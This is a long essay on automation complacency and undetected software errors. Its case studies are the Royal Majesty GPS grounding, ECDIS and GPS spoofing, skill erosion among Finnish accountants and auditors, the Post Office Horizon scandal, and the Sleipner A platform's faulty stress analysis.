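A comparison with the ship's true position would have set off the alarm quickly. The error grew to 17 miles in about 33.5 hours, or roughly 940 metres an hour. At that rate, it would have passed the 200-metre limit in about 13 minutes. The drift may have been slower at first, but even at 0.32 knots, the NTSB's estimate for the wind-driven current alone, the alarm would have sounded after about 20 minutes.

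No instrument on board was accurate enough to check the GPS position to within 200 metres in mid-ocean. The obvious second source was Loran-C, which calculates a position from radio stations on land. Near Bermuda, the navigator expected Loran-C and GPS to differ by half a mile to a mile even when both were working, so a 200-metre limit would have caused constant false alarms. The drift would have reached a two-mile limit in about four hours, or six if a mile of ordinary error hid part of the gap. The officers would then have had more than a day to find the fault before the ship ran aground.

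The autopilot's check also had a weakness that independent measurements would not have fixed. Whenever the two positions agreed to within 200 metres, the autopilot accepted the receiver's position and restarted its own estimate from there. The check could therefore detect a sudden jump in the receiver's position, but not an error that grew by only a few metres between updates, because each restart removed the gap before it could reach 200 metres. STN Atlas had good reason to include the restarts, because dead reckoning drifts even when all the equipment is working. Without them, the same wind would have set off the alarm within a quarter of an hour on a ship with no faults.

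The crew had seen the navigation system detect jumps in position many times. When something blocked or disturbed the satellite signal for a few minutes, the map on the radar display moved about erratically and the alarm usually sounded. The officers called this "chopping" and had a routine for it. They regularly noticed these visible, loud GPS faults but missed a silent failure for 33 hours, which is the closest the case comes to a controlled comparison of obvious and silent faults.

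Those episodes probably also taught the officers that a GPS fault always sets off the alarm. According to the NTSB, the officers should have checked the receiver's status codes and used the alarm only as a backup, but they came to rely on the alarm alone. It cites a 1987 airliner crash in Romulus, Michigan, where the crew apparently relied on a warning system instead of checking the flaps before take-off. Four months before the *Royal Majesty* accident, the company had moved the ship's antenna to reduce chopping. This worked, so the officers had fewer reminders that GPS could fail.

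### What the officers could have used

| Check | Independent of the fault? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly positions on the paper chart | No, copied from the GPS receiver | Matched the route |
| Ship's position on the electronic map | No, taken from the GPS receiver | Matched the route |
| Loran-C receiver | Yes | Correct at the grounding, but not compared systematically |
| Depth alarm | Yes | Left at its harbour setting of 0 metres instead of 3 |
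| Radar | Yes | Range too short to show Nantucket during the last watch |
| Buoys | Yes, if identified | One misidentified, the next never seen |
| Lookouts' reports | Yes | Acknowledged, but not acted on |

The captain required officers to plot the ship's position on the chart every hour. This took effort and looked diligent, but the officers copied the coordinates from the GPS receiver, so their plots were bound to agree with the electronic map. Company rules required officers to check the position at least every 30 minutes but didn't specify how. The GPS and Loran-C receivers were both within easy reach of an officer working on the chart, so comparing their readings would have taken seconds, and the officers had more than thirty hourly opportunities to do it.

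The chief officer testified that he compared the GPS and Loran-C positions at 17:00 and 18:00 on the last day, and that Loran-C put the ship about a mile southeast of the GPS position. His account is hard to believe because, at a steady drift, the GPS position would have been wrong by about 14 miles at 17:00, and the ship was to the west of it. The NTSB found no sign that Loran-C was malfunctioning and concluded that the officers had not been deliberately cross-checking.

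At about 18:45 the chief officer saw a radar echo where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston shipping lanes. The echo probably came from a different buoy, which marked a wreck about 15 miles to the west-southwest. The error in the ship's plotted position happened to be about the same size and in the same direction, so the wrong buoy appeared in the right place on the map. Glare from the sunset kept him from seeing the buoy properly. The master asked three times whether he had seen the entrance buoy, and the chief officer finally reported that the ship had passed it. Radar was an independent source, but a single echo could have come from almost anything, and the chief officer used the faulty position to interpret it.

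The second officer took over at 20:00 and received much clearer evidence that the ship was off course. Lookouts reported a yellow light, then several high red lights. The red lights were on Nantucket radio towers that ships in the Boston lanes normally cannot see. The second officer never saw the second buoy in the lanes, but he told the master that he had. He later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and that perhaps the radar had not picked up the buoy. The lookouts then reported blue and white water ahead, a sign of shallows, but the ship sailed on through it.

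The officers didn't look at Loran-C or the depth display, but too little searching was only part of the trouble, as is probably true of unmarked cancers. The second officer also explained away the evidence that other people brought him. A louder alarm addresses the failure to look, but may not be enough to stop an officer from explaining evidence away.

One warning came at about 20:45, when a fishing boat radioed "the cruise boat" and gave the ship's actual position. The second officer believed he was about 17 miles from there, so the call seemed meant for another ship. The NTSB thought it reasonable that he did not answer, partly because of that gap.

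Jim Austin, a former navy navigator, thinks the investigators blamed the automation too much. In Professional Mariner's *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal, Part II*, he argues that the overriding cause was the failure to use all the available information, and that any of several routine practices would have alerted the officers. He is right about the practices, but three officers and a master, all properly certified, missed the error over several watches. When that many people make the same mistake, replacing them with more careful people won't reliably prevent it.

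### The design changes

The NTSB recommended that bridge systems take positions from several independent receivers, compare them automatically and warn the crew of large differences. It also wanted autopilots to detect invalid data, and alarms to continue until someone silenced them. It concluded that the console should have displayed the status of critical equipment. It called for failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers list the ways each component can fail and trace how each failure would affect the rest of the system. Such an analysis would probably have exposed the *Royal Majesty*'s problem, but the equipment makers could not have done it separately, because the fault lay in the connection between their products.

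After the accident, the cruise line installed a different receiver with no dead-reckoning mode. When it loses the satellites, it sends no position, which should immediately set off the autopilot's alarm, as the NTSB noted in its interim letter. In this respect the less capable receiver was safer, because the original one had kept the failure hidden by substituting a reasonable estimate when it lost its data.

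All of these changes except the comparison of independent receivers depend on some part of the system detecting that it has failed. They would have prevented this accident, but they do not protect against a receiver that calculates a wrong position from signals it treats as valid.

### Electronic charts and the cost of checking

Most large ships now navigate with an ECDIS, an electronic chart that continuously shows the ship's position. A series of groundings since 2008 led the British and Danish marine accident investigators, MAIB and DMAIB, to examine how crews use it. Their *Application and usability of ECDIS safety study* (2021) drew on interviews with 155 users and observations on 31 ships in European waters in 2018.

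DMAIB's full report, *ECDIS Application and Usability*, describes officers who trust the displayed position because it is nearly always right. To check it by hand, they must take bearings or distances to known objects and enter them with a trackball, which some found awkward. Some saw these checks as counterproductive because they seldom reveal a discrepancy. Only officers who had experienced bad chart data or a satellite failure without warning fully appreciated why they should check. One inspection record quoted in the report describes a ship that sailed from Basra to Fujairah in 2018, the length of the Persian Gulf, using only GPS positions.

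Radar overlay makes checking the ship's position much easier. It draws the radar picture on top of the chart, so if the position is wrong, the two coastlines do not line up. Radar measures distance and direction from the ship itself, so the check does not depend on the satellites. The officer only has to glance at a screen already in use. A tanker's second officer called the overlay the most important thing for navigation because it confirms that the chart shows the right position.

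Some ship inspectors nevertheless refused to accept overlay and wanted to see manually plotted positions. One argument against overlay was that it is difficult to audit, which is true because a glance leaves no record. But the *Royal Majesty*'s crew kept an excellent record of hourly plots without verifying the ship's position.

The *Royal Majesty* also shows the limits of overlay. Its radar display already combined radar echoes with a simple map of the route and buoys. On the evening of the accident, the one echo that mattered matched the map. With the radar set to a 12-mile range during the last watch, the outline of Nantucket would not have matched. Overlay therefore works best near a distinctive coast with the radar at a suitable range, and it does not help in mid-ocean, where there is no land to compare with the map.

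The study also gives reason not to rely on more alarms, because electronic charts produce so many that officers often silence or ignore them. It cites a 2019 survey by the insurer Shipowners in which 45 percent of respondents, and 60 percent of third officers, agreed that crews silence alarms without investigating. gCaptain (2017) reports that before the *Muros* grounded on a sandbank off eastern England, the crew changed the route without checking it at a suitable scale, and the chart system's safeguards were "overlooked, disabled or ignored". The satellite position was not the problem. The continuous alarm that the NTSB recommended would have been hard to miss on a quiet bridge in 1995, but officers might miss it among dozens of others.

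### When the satellite position is false

Deliberate interference has made wrong positions more common. Jamming drowns out satellite signals, so the receiver loses its position. Spoofing replaces them with false signals, so the receiver calculates a wrong position and reports it as valid. In *367,000-Ship Study, 22 GPS Spoofing Hot Spots* (2026), the Resilient Navigation and Timing Foundation, which campaigns for backups to GPS, describes a Georgia Tech study that found 22 spoofing hot spots. The article also mentions the *MSC Antonia*, which ran aground off Jeddah in May 2025, but the mention alone does not establish that spoofing was the cause. Yachting Monthly's *Navigating blind* (2026) calls jamming and spoofing rife in some parts of the world.

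Crews do notice some GPS interference. *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* (Haley and Goward, 2026) begins with seven ships approaching Long Beach late one night in January 2026. All seven crews made radio calls, but a crew that noticed nothing would not have called.

Most of the remedies from 1995 do not work against spoofing. A spoofed receiver still marks its data as valid, and its screen does not go blank. A second GPS receiver will probably show the same wrong position, because both pick up the same false signals. The British and Danish study expresses the hope that ships could eventually verify their position automatically by using several satellite systems, such as GPS and Europe's Galileo. That would help if one system failed, but an attacker may be able to jam or imitate more than one. The study also mentions new land-based radio systems, which would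 be more independent. Loran-C can no longer provide an independent check in American waters, because the United States shut it down in 2010.

The cross-check that failed on the *Royal Majesty* would be more useful here. Speed and heading are measured on board, not by satellite, so a false position that suddenly jumped by several miles would set off the alarm. A gradual deception could still get through because of the restarts. If an autopilot of that design accepted a new position every minute, an attacker could shift the position by 100 metres each time, well below the 200-metre limit, and put the ship 6 kilometres off within an hour. An officer comparing the radar picture with the coastline would have a good chance of noticing the error.

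### How good is the evidence for these practices?

The case for radar overlay, visual bearings and a second position source rests mainly on reasoning about how errors arise. This reasoning is strong because these checks do not use the satellite signal and so can reveal its errors. In the accident, the people on the bridge had such evidence available but did not use it. The interviews explain why officers skip the checks. Neither the accident nor the interviews show how often officers who use a given practice catch a wrong position. Researchers have measured how often pilots and dispatchers catch errors when planning routes, and a simulator experiment could do the same for ships' officers by slowly shifting the displayed position for some crews with radar overlay and some without it.

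The evidence for skill erosion is weaker still. The *Royal Majesty*'s officers could still navigate, but they had no reason to look for an error. The master had been at sea for 32 years and the chief officer since 1971, and none of the officers had worked with an integrated bridge system before this ship. When the ship swerved unexpectedly at 22:20, the master ran to the bridge, switched on the second radar at a 12-mile range and saw at once that Nantucket was less than 10 miles away. He found the error in less than five minutes, but it had gone unnoticed for 33 hours and it was too late to turn.

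Officers who have only used electronic charts may be in a different position. *Overreliance on ECDIS Technology* (Kristić, Žuškin and colleagues) warns that overreliance may erode basic navigation skills such as orientation. The DMAIB study expects paper-chart skills to fade as officers who have never used paper charts join the profession. It also found that most users had no formal training in detecting or diagnosing a malfunction, and that masters were reluctant to disconnect the GPS for a drill. Both concerns about skills are plausible, but the DMAIB study did not test whether younger officers take longer than older ones to find a wrong position once they suspect it.

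## How did accounting software that was almost always right leave accountants unable to check it?

Unlike the officers of the *Royal Majesty*, who could still navigate but saw no reason to check their position, accountants at a Finnish firm had plenty of reason to check their figures but no longer knew how. For years a program had done one of their hardest tasks, apparently without mistakes, and they discovered they had lost the skill only when the firm removed the program.

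Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, reconstructed the case from 25 interviews with 16 people. The unnamed firm has nearly 1,000 employees and keeps the books of other companies, including energy companies with a lot of expensive equipment. The researchers were asking about automation in general when, in the first round of interviews, three experienced accountants said they were struggling with work the software used to do. Few companies would tell outsiders about such a problem, so documented cases are rare.

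### What the software did out of sight

The task was fixed-asset accounting, which means tracking how buildings, vehicles and machines lose value. A company spreads the cost of a machine over several years and calls each year's portion depreciation. It calculates depreciation once for its accounts and once for its tax return, under different rules.

Suppose a company buys a machine for €100,000. Each year it writes off €10,000 in its accounts and claims 25 percent of the remaining value for tax.

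| Year | Depreciation in the accounts | Depreciation for tax | Cumulative difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €10,000 | €25,000 | €15,000 |
| 2 | €10,000 | €18,750 | €23,750 |
| 3 | €10,000 | €14,063 | €27,813 |
| 4 | €10,000 | €10,547 | €28,359 |
| 5 | €10,000 | €7,910 | €26,270 |

Someone has to record the last column every year and carry it forward. If nobody does so for two years, the records for this one machine are out by €23,750, even though both depreciation figures are correct in each year. With hundreds of assets bought at different times, the total mismatch is very hard to trace.

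*Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018), an earlier account of the same case, explains why the work is notoriously difficult in Finland. A company may write an asset off in its accounts before claiming the deduction for tax, which leaves the unclaimed part "on the shelf" and requires extra forms. The law and the tax office's guidelines give little practical advice on filling in these forms, so accountants learned mostly by doing the work.

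With the software, accountants entered purchase prices and chose a depreciation method. The program calculated both sets of figures, recorded the differences, and produced a report laid out like the tax office's form. The vendor updated the program whenever the law changed.

### Three habits that lapsed

The accountants were still legally responsible for the results. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues report that the accountants gradually stopped following the steps of the calculation, keeping up with the law, and assessing the output before sending it off.

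The software came with help for all of these. Accountants could press a key to see the logic behind each step, or extract a spreadsheet showing how the program had calculated a particular value. The software also notified users of legal changes, and the vendor ran training courses. But the accountants rarely opened the explanations, and the firm required only one of them, its "key user", to attend outside training and teach the rest. Amy, one of the others (all the names are pseudonyms), recalled tuning out during the internal sessions because the software would apply the new rules anyway.

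The tax office sometimes queried an unusual item, which could have served as an independent check. But the software also supplied text for answering likely questions, and an accountant called Mary copied it into her replies without much thought. The tax office was then comparing the software's figures with explanations from the same software. Those explanations may well have been right, but queries no longer sent accountants back to the calculation as they once would have.

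Relying on the software may have been reasonable. Suppose it was right in 999 cases out of 1,000, and the accountants went from catching all of its errors to catching none. By the break-even rule, the software would have to improve their accuracy on the other cases by only 0.1 percentage points to make up for that. Errors and unclear items in the reports had been frequent before the software arrived, so the real improvement was probably far larger. But the rule doesn't account for the risk that a mistake in a program can affect every client at once, or that the program may one day become unavailable.

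### What happened when the firm removed it

In 2015 the firm's managers decided to move all accounting onto one general system, which had no special functions for fixed assets. They did not realise how much work the old software did. The accountants could not tell them, because some of its steps had never been visible to users. According to the 2018 account, the managers left out the function that allocated depreciation differences because they thought it was a luxury. Nobody did the allocation by hand. The key user, unhappy with the decision, left the firm soon afterwards.

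Eventually the balance sheets stopped matching. The firm had to hire consultants from the old software's vendor to trace the differences and produce correct tax reports, and a client asked how it could trust the firm's figures. Carol, who ran the unit and knew fixed-asset accounting well, had asked one accountant where certain numbers in a tax report came from, and the accountant answered that they came from the software's report.

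The two papers differ on how the mismatch was discovered. In the 2023 version, clients and the tax office started asking about it some months after the change. In the 2018 version, by Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, the accountants noticed it themselves, and the differences had gone unallocated for two years. The firm had used the software for over a decade according to the earlier paper, and for seven years according to the later one. How the mismatch was discovered matters because accountants who spotted it would have kept some ability to see that something was wrong, even if they couldn't say what. The later paper draws on more interviews, but some took place five years after the event.

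Nobody can work out a catch rate from this case, because the missing entries were not the old software's errors and the accountants remembered that software as faultless, although the vendor did correct some errors over the years. The case is evidence about lost skill, but only four of the interviewees had experienced that loss themselves, and no one had tested them before the software arrived. Amy and Mary had joined the department around that time and had never mastered the harder parts of the work, so they could not have forgotten them. They were the second generation that Bainbridge had worried about in 1983. Sue is a better example of skill erosion. She had been at the firm for 15 years and had extensive experience with fixed assets, but she too felt unsure how to do the task.

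The accountants recovered by studying the law, attending courses that were now compulsory, and working backwards from the old program's reports to find out how it had calculated the figures. By mid-2017 their skills were clearly improving. One manager thought his staff would now be more likely to wonder whether a number made sense if a program calculated it wrongly.

### The feedback model

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explained the decline by adapting a diagram from management theory called "shifting the burden". The standard example is a tired person who drinks coffee instead of sleeping more. The coffee works at once, which takes away the pressure to deal with the lack of sleep.

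The accountants' task was slow and complicated. Practice can make such work easy, but that takes years, whereas software helps immediately. People who rely on the software and see no problems become complacent, so they follow the calculation less closely and learn less. As their skill declines, the task becomes harder to do without the software, and they rely on it more.

A second feedback loop involves managers. The software frees staff for other work, and the firm's results improve. Since nothing seems to be going wrong, managers have no business reason to insist on training, so staff practise even less.

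The researchers also think the explanation function increased reliance on the software. Knowing they could look up the reasoning reassured the accountants, who then didn't look it up. This doesn't settle whether explanations help people who do read them.

The model fits the case well because the researchers built it from the case. It contains no rates, so it can't predict how many years it takes an accountant to lose the ability to check the output. The researchers presented it to four practitioners at two other accounting companies, who found it clear and convincing. Their response shows that the problem is familiar in the trade, but it doesn't test the model. The model is most useful for suggesting what managers could monitor. Skill is hard to measure while the software is working, but a manager can see whether anyone opens the explanations, attends the training or questions a report.

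### The theory of technology dominance

Accounting researchers had predicted something like this long before. In 1998 Vicky Arnold and Steve Sutton proposed the theory of technology dominance, partly to explain why large accounting firms had given up on expert systems (programs that imitate a specialist's reasoning) after promoting them a decade earlier. Sutton, Arnold and Holt (2022) restate and expand the theory in *An Extension of the Theory of Technology Dominance*, and the expanded version appeared in a journal in 2023.

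According to the theory, inexperienced people readily rely on such a program, while experienced people do so when the task is hard, they know the program, and it works through the problem roughly as they would. An expert whose expertise matches the program's and who works with it as a colleague should make better decisions than before. A novice runs a greater risk of deciding badly, because a novice cannot tell whether the program's advice is reasonable. The theory also predicts that, over the long term, users will lose skill or never acquire it, and that a profession that depends on such programs will stop adding to its own knowledge.

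The extension adds 19 propositions, one of which bears directly on Sue's experience. If experts can choose when to engage with a program they trust, they will gradually stop, and after a long enough break they will be little better prepared than novices. The original theory had assumed that experts would stay involved.

The theory has so many propositions that almost any bad outcome fits one of them, and Sutton and colleagues concede that the claim about whole professions is difficult to test. They also cite research on internet search to support the idea that the parts of the brain used for memory are shrinking, but the best-known study they cite, published by Betsy Sparrow and others in 2011, tested what people remembered and did not scan anyone's brain. Their evidence for skill erosion already includes the Finnish firm, which they describe as a corporate finance department, so the case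 does not provide separate support for the theory.

The theory does better on short-term effects. In an experiment by Seow (2011), which Sutton and colleagues review, novices looked for weaknesses in a company's internal controls, the procedures that prevent fraud and error. Some had to record whether each control on a list was present. Others saw a similar list but could write down strengths and weaknesses freely. Those who had to follow the list missed more of the weaknesses that were not on it. Radiologists make the same omission error with unmarked cancers. Both groups of novices had much the same information, so the error came from the way the program made people work.

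### What do auditors know without their usual software?

Auditors examine other companies' accounts, and large audit firms have built software that guides them through the work. Dowling and Leech (2007), in *Audit support systems and decision aids*, studied the systems at five international firms and defined how restrictive each was. The more restrictive a system is, the more it prescribes what the auditor does and in what order.

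Firms have good reasons to prefer restrictive systems, which make work consistent across thousands of employees and leave a record they can show regulators. In a later study of one of the four largest firms, junior auditors thought they were better than their predecessors because the system made the work so easy. More experienced colleagues doubted that the junior auditors could do the work without the system.

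Dowling, Leech and Moroney (2008), in *Audit Support System Design and the Declarative Knowledge of Long-Term Users*, tested this at three major international firms. They asked auditors with an average of about six years' experience to list the main business risks facing clients in an industry they knew, without using their firm's software. Auditors whose usual system gave them little decision support listed more of the relevant risks.

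This is a reasonable test of one part of checking, because an auditor who can't think of a risk is unlikely to notice that the software has left it out. But with only three firms, the effect of the systems can't be separated from other differences between the firms, such as whom they hire and how they train them. A similar comparison of two firms, by Stuart and Prawitt (2012), helps a little. Auditors from the more formalised firm did just as well as those from the other firm on two simple tasks, but significantly worse on two complex ones. If the more formalised firm had hired weaker people, they would probably have done worse on the simple tasks too, unless those tasks were too easy to reveal a difference.

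Axelsen (2012), in *Continued use of intelligent decision aids and auditor knowledge*, interviewed 19 senior auditors in three offices and analysed the transcripts with text-analysis software. Greater dependence on a decision aid and more time spent with one were both associated with less knowledge of facts and of how to do the work. This evidence is weaker because interviews are a poor substitute for testing what people know. The effect could also run the other way, since auditors who know less have more reason to depend on the aid.

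An experiment by McCall and colleagues (2008) avoids the problem of comparing different firms. One group of accountants learned a subject with a computer system that gave them easy access to the material, and another group learned it by searching through printed documents. The first group did better on projects while they had the system. Several weeks later, when neither group had any materials, the first group remembered less and did worse. They had learned less to begin with rather than lost an old skill, which is closer to Amy's situation than to Sue's. Most of the research concerns people at the start of their careers, and there is much less evidence that experienced professionals forget what they once knew.

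### Can a better screen teach the user?

Designers might be able to build teaching into software that would otherwise prevent people from learning. Arnold, Collier and colleagues (2018), in *Can Knowledge Based Systems Be Designed to Counteract Deskilling Effects?*, tried this with 67 junior insolvency specialists in Australia, accountants who take over failing companies and decide whether to close, sell or rescue them. They had an average of 21 months of experience in the field. The study appeared in a journal in 2023.

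The participants spent three days on re-enacted cases, with real documents and filmed interviews. For six of the cases they used an expert system called INSOLVE. The researchers varied two features of the system. Some participants saw an alphabetical list of 25 pieces of information about the company, of the kind a specialist would consider. Others saw the same items on a map showing how 14 experts connected them. Some had to open the program's explanations themselves, while for others they appeared automatically, starting with definitions and moving on to strategy by the third day.

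Before and after the training, each participant arranged the 25 items on a screen by how closely related the items were. The researchers scored each arrangement from 0 to 1 on how closely it resembled the experts' map, and counted scores above 0.3 as strong agreement.

| Layout | Explanations | People | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabetical | On request | 12 | 0.212 | 0.197 |
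| Alphabetical | Automatic | 20 | 0.230 | 0.248 |
| Experts' map | On request | 13 | 0.248 | 0.272 |
| Experts' map | Automatic | 22 | 0.238 | 0.274 |

People who used the ordinary version learned nothing measurable, while the other groups became slightly more like the experts. Arnold and colleagues conclude that both features can offset some of the deskilling.

That seems too generous. The p-value for the automatic explanations is 0.10, and the published statistics imply a one-sided test. The usual two-sided test would give about 0.2, which is weak evidence of any effect. The result for the experts' map is firmer (about 0.03 on a two-sided test), but participants had looked at the experts' arrangement for two days before arranging the same items themselves, so they may just have remembered the picture. The researchers also couldn't assign people at random, because each session used one version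 of the program and the firms chose the session that suited them.

The experiment had no group that worked without INSOLVE throughout, so it can't show whether the improved versions taught as much as unaided practice would have. It also didn't test whether anyone could spot bad advice from the program. Showing explanations automatically is still worth pursuing because it at least gets them onto the screen. Almost nobody opened the ones in the Finnish software, though they were good.

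### AI in audit firms

Audit firms now use machine learning for parts of their work. *AI Use in Auditing* (Seethamraju and Hecimovic, 2025) reports interviews with 14 people, mostly partners and managers at the four largest firms. These firms used AI only for narrow tasks, such as a first pass through a large batch of expense documents, which an auditor then reviewed. One firm had more than 10,000 people in 14 countries on its AI platform. Use was generally optional, but managers who chose not to use a tool had to explain why.

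The interviewees had seen no loss of competence so far, and several thought that in future auditors would not need the skills that the tools replaced. Others worried about people at the start of their careers. A partner said that if the firm automates only small routine tasks, the AI does not learn enough to be useful, but if the firm gives it work that requires judgement, the auditors lose their own ability to judge.

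These reports are only mildly reassuring, because many of the interviewees were responsible for the tools and no one measured what the auditors could do without them. Managers at the Finnish firm would have given an equally favourable report in 2014. The claim that routine skills are becoming obsolete also needs more support, because auditors who review an AI's first pass are using what they learned by going through documents themselves. A firm could find out fairly cheaply whether its newest auditors still learn these skills by giving them documents with known errors and no AI, and comparing their results with those of earlier recruits on the same set.

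### The Post Office operators who noticed

At the British Post Office, the people using the software easily noticed that its figures were wrong. From 1999 the Post Office installed Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. Self-employed subpostmasters ran most of these branches. Horizon recorded each transaction and calculated how much cash the branch should have. The subpostmaster then counted the cash.

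Counting the cash is an excellent check on the software, because the notes in the drawer do not depend on it. When the count differed from the software's total, the subpostmaster knew at once that something was wrong. But a count cannot show whether somebody stole the money, a clerk typed the wrong amount, or the software recorded a transaction twice. To find that out, a subpostmaster needed the detailed transaction records, which Fujitsu held. The reports available in the branch were much more limited.

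Subpostmasters also could not refuse the figure. The High Court judge Peter Fraser wrote in the first of his two main judgments in *Bates v Post Office* (2019) that Horizon offered no way to dispute a shortfall on the screen. To continue trading into the next period, subpostmasters had to pay the money or agree to settle it with the Post Office later. They could call a helpline. Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington in northern England, called it 91 times as his unexplained shortfalls grew to about £25,000. The Post Office sued him, and he could not afford a lawyer. He lost in 2007 and went bankrupt after the court ordered him to pay £321,000 in costs.

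In his second judgment, in December 2019, Fraser found that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls and had done so many times, and that the system did not alert subpostmasters to the bugs. He also found that Fujitsu's staff could change a branch's data remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had long denied. By then the courts had convicted hundreds of subpostmasters of theft, fraud or false accounting. In *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021), the Court of Appeal quashed 39 of these convictions. It held that the Post Office had failed to investigate and disclose Horizon's problems, and had in effect left defendants to prove that no money was missing.

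The Post Office maintained that Horizon was robust, and most of the time it did work. But a low overall error rate is weak evidence about what caused a particular shortfall. Suppose that software bugs create a large unexplained shortfall in one monthly account in 10,000, and that theft does so equally often. Horizon would then be free of such errors 99.99 percent of the time, yet half of the people accused of theft over these shortfalls would be innocent. The only way to identify them would be to examine the transactions in each case.

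The first volume of the public inquiry's final report, published by its chairman, Wyn Williams, in July 2025, concludes that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the original version of Horizon could make errors. The Post Office continued to maintain that Horizon's data was accurate. Castleton had noticed the shortfalls but could not correct the accounts himself. He needed someone with access to the records who would consider that the computer might be wrong.

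## Why did engineers accept a wrong stress calculation, and which checks find such errors?

Unlike the subpostmasters, the engineers who designed the Sleipner A gas platform could look at every step of the calculation and change the design if they didn't believe the result. An engineer could have found the main error by hand in a few minutes, given some reason to check the wall it affected. Nobody found it, and in August 1991 the platform's concrete base sank in a Norwegian fjord.

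### How finite element analysis works

Engineers need to know the forces inside a structure to make each part strong enough. They can use standard formulas for simple beams, but for complicated shapes they usually use finite element analysis. They divide a model of the structure into small pieces, called elements, joined at their corners. A computer program then calculates how far each corner moves under the load, based on a simple approximation of how each element deforms, and uses those movements to calculate the stress (force per unit of area) inside each element.

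The calculated stress depends on how the engineer divides the structure into pieces. Where stress changes quickly over a short distance, one large piece can't represent the change. Smaller pieces capture it better but need more computing. Most commercial programs also ensure only that the pieces fit together without gaps. The stresses they report balance the load only approximately, and with large pieces the imbalance can be serious. The output looks the same whether or not the imbalance is serious, so this is another silent failure.

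### The loss of Sleipner A

The base was a cluster of 24 concrete cells, four of which extended upwards as shafts to carry the deck. To fit the deck, the builders had to sink the base almost completely, about 20 metres deeper than it would sit at sea. They would then float the deck over it and pump water out until the base rose and lifted the deck. Small triangular shafts, called tricells, filled the gaps where the cells met. They were open at the top, so water filled them and pressed hard on their walls.

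The designers couldn't just thicken the walls to be safe, because the base had to float (Collins, Vecchio and colleagues, 2000, *Failure of an Offshore Platform*). The designers specified 490 millimetres for the curved outer walls instead of 500, which suggests they thought their calculations were precise. Collins and Vecchio studied the failure for the Norwegian firm responsible for the design.

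On 23 August 1991, the crew heard a loud bang when the base was about five metres short of its planned depth. According to Draugen Industriminne's *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (2018), almost 1,000 tonnes of water a minute poured into one of the shafts. The base sank in about 18 minutes, and all 22 people on board escaped. The total loss was about $700 million.

Statoil, the state company that operated the field, considered 24 other causes before concluding that the tricell walls and their joints were too weak. Oil & Gas Journal's *Statoil Cites Design Errors in Sleipner Structure Loss* (1991) lists three errors. The finite element analysis, which divided the whole structure into 23,000 pieces, gave shear forces (forces that tend to slide one part of a wall past the next) in the failed area that were only 53 percent of the correct values. The designers had also arranged the steel bars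 in the corners badly, and had given the joints the same shear reinforcement as the walls without designing the joints separately.

The bars across the corners were about a metre long, and Collins and colleagues concluded that the failure occurred around their ends. Stirrups, small steel ties that resist shear, ran up the lower part of the wall and stopped just below where it broke. The wall failed under about 65 metres of water. They estimated that it would have held another 20 metres if the stirrups had continued upwards or the bars had been half a metre longer. Either change would have been enough for the operation, which required 70 metres, but not for the 105 metres needed for a normal safety margin.

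### A few lines of arithmetic

NAFEMS, an international association for engineering simulation, published the tricell as an exercise for its members. In NAFEMS's *The Sleipner Incident* (2016), the simplified wall spans 5 metres between two thick corners, with water pressing evenly on one side. Take a horizontal strip of this wall one metre high. If the pressure is *p* and the span is *L*, the water pushes on the strip with a force of *pL*. The wall isn't moving, so the two ends must hold all of that force, and by symmetry each holds half:

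*V* = *pL*/2 = 2.5*p*.

The shear force *V* doesn't depend on the thickness of the wall, the quality of the concrete or how anyone draws the pieces. Sixty-five metres of water presses on each square metre with about 65 tonnes, so the strip carries about 325 tonnes and each end holds half of that, about 163 tonnes.

An analysis that gave 53 percent of the correct force would put only 86 tonnes at each end. Together the ends would hold back 172 tonnes, and nothing would hold back the other 153.

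Bending is a little harder to work out because it depends on how much the corners rotate. If they are rigid, the bending moment at each end is *pL*²/12, or about 2.08*p*. Real corners rotate slightly, and a detailed analysis gave about seven-eighths of that figure, so the hand calculation overestimates the moment, which is the safe direction.

The exercise also reproduces the error in the stress calculation. NAFEMS used a type of piece whose stress is calculated at a single point in the middle. In a rectangular piece, that stress happens to equal the average shear stress through the wall at that point. With skewed pieces like those in the Sleipner model, the resulting shear force was wrong by about 48 percent at that point, and by 62 percent if an engineer took it as the force at the end of the wall. The original engineers used large pieces because they were modelling the entire platform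 on the computers of the time.

The same kind of model gives the right answer when engineers use the forces at the corners of the pieces instead of the stresses inside them. Unlike the stresses, these forces balance the load exactly. When NAFEMS added these forces up correctly along the end of the wall, the shear force came to 2.5*p* however coarse the model was.

### Why nobody looked at that wall

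The software examined several thousand places on the structure under several hundred load combinations, more than any team could repeat by hand. It therefore listed the critical places, which the engineers could check manually.

The ends of the tricell walls were not on the list because, according to Collins and colleagues, the finite element analysis understated the load there and the design rule overstated the wall's strength. By that rule, the wall should have held until the water reached 120 metres. If this figure assumes the correct shear force, as it seems to, using only 53 percent of that force would have raised it to more than 200 metres. This rough scaling suggests that the weakest wall on the platform would have appeared about twice as strong as it needed to be.

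The manual checks were not independent, because engineers had used the faulty analysis to choose where to make them. The autopilot's cross-check on the *Royal Majesty* had a similar weakness.

Statoil found that the design relied on the global analysis with few independent evaluations of its results, and that the computer sized the parts with too little control over the separate steps. It thought internal checks at the builder (Norwegian Contractors) and a subcontractor should have revealed the errors. The errors got through even though the quality assurance was, according to Collins and colleagues, expensive and very formal.

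An engineer would have had to identify the tricell wall by thinking about how the structure carries water pressure, preferably before seeing any output. This is easier to say after the accident, but the replacement platform is evidence that the structure was simple enough to analyze by hand. The lost gas was worth perhaps $1 million a day and correcting the software would have taken a long time, so the engineers went back to the slide-rule methods used 20 years earlier for the first platforms of this type. They designed the entire base by hand, and the builders had finished most of it before the new computer results were ready. The base received its deck successfully in April 1993. However, the designers knew exactly where the first base had failed, which was a large advantage.

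### Would the right force have been enough?

Statoil's investigators thought that correct forces alone would not have produced a correct design, because the joint needed its own detailed analysis. The figures from Toronto support this view. The wall needed to hold 105 metres of water, and by the design rule it could hold 120. An engineer who corrected the shear force and applied the rule could therefore still have approved the wall. Discovering that the force was nearly double the original calculation might well have prompted a closer look at the joint, but nobody can know whether it would have.

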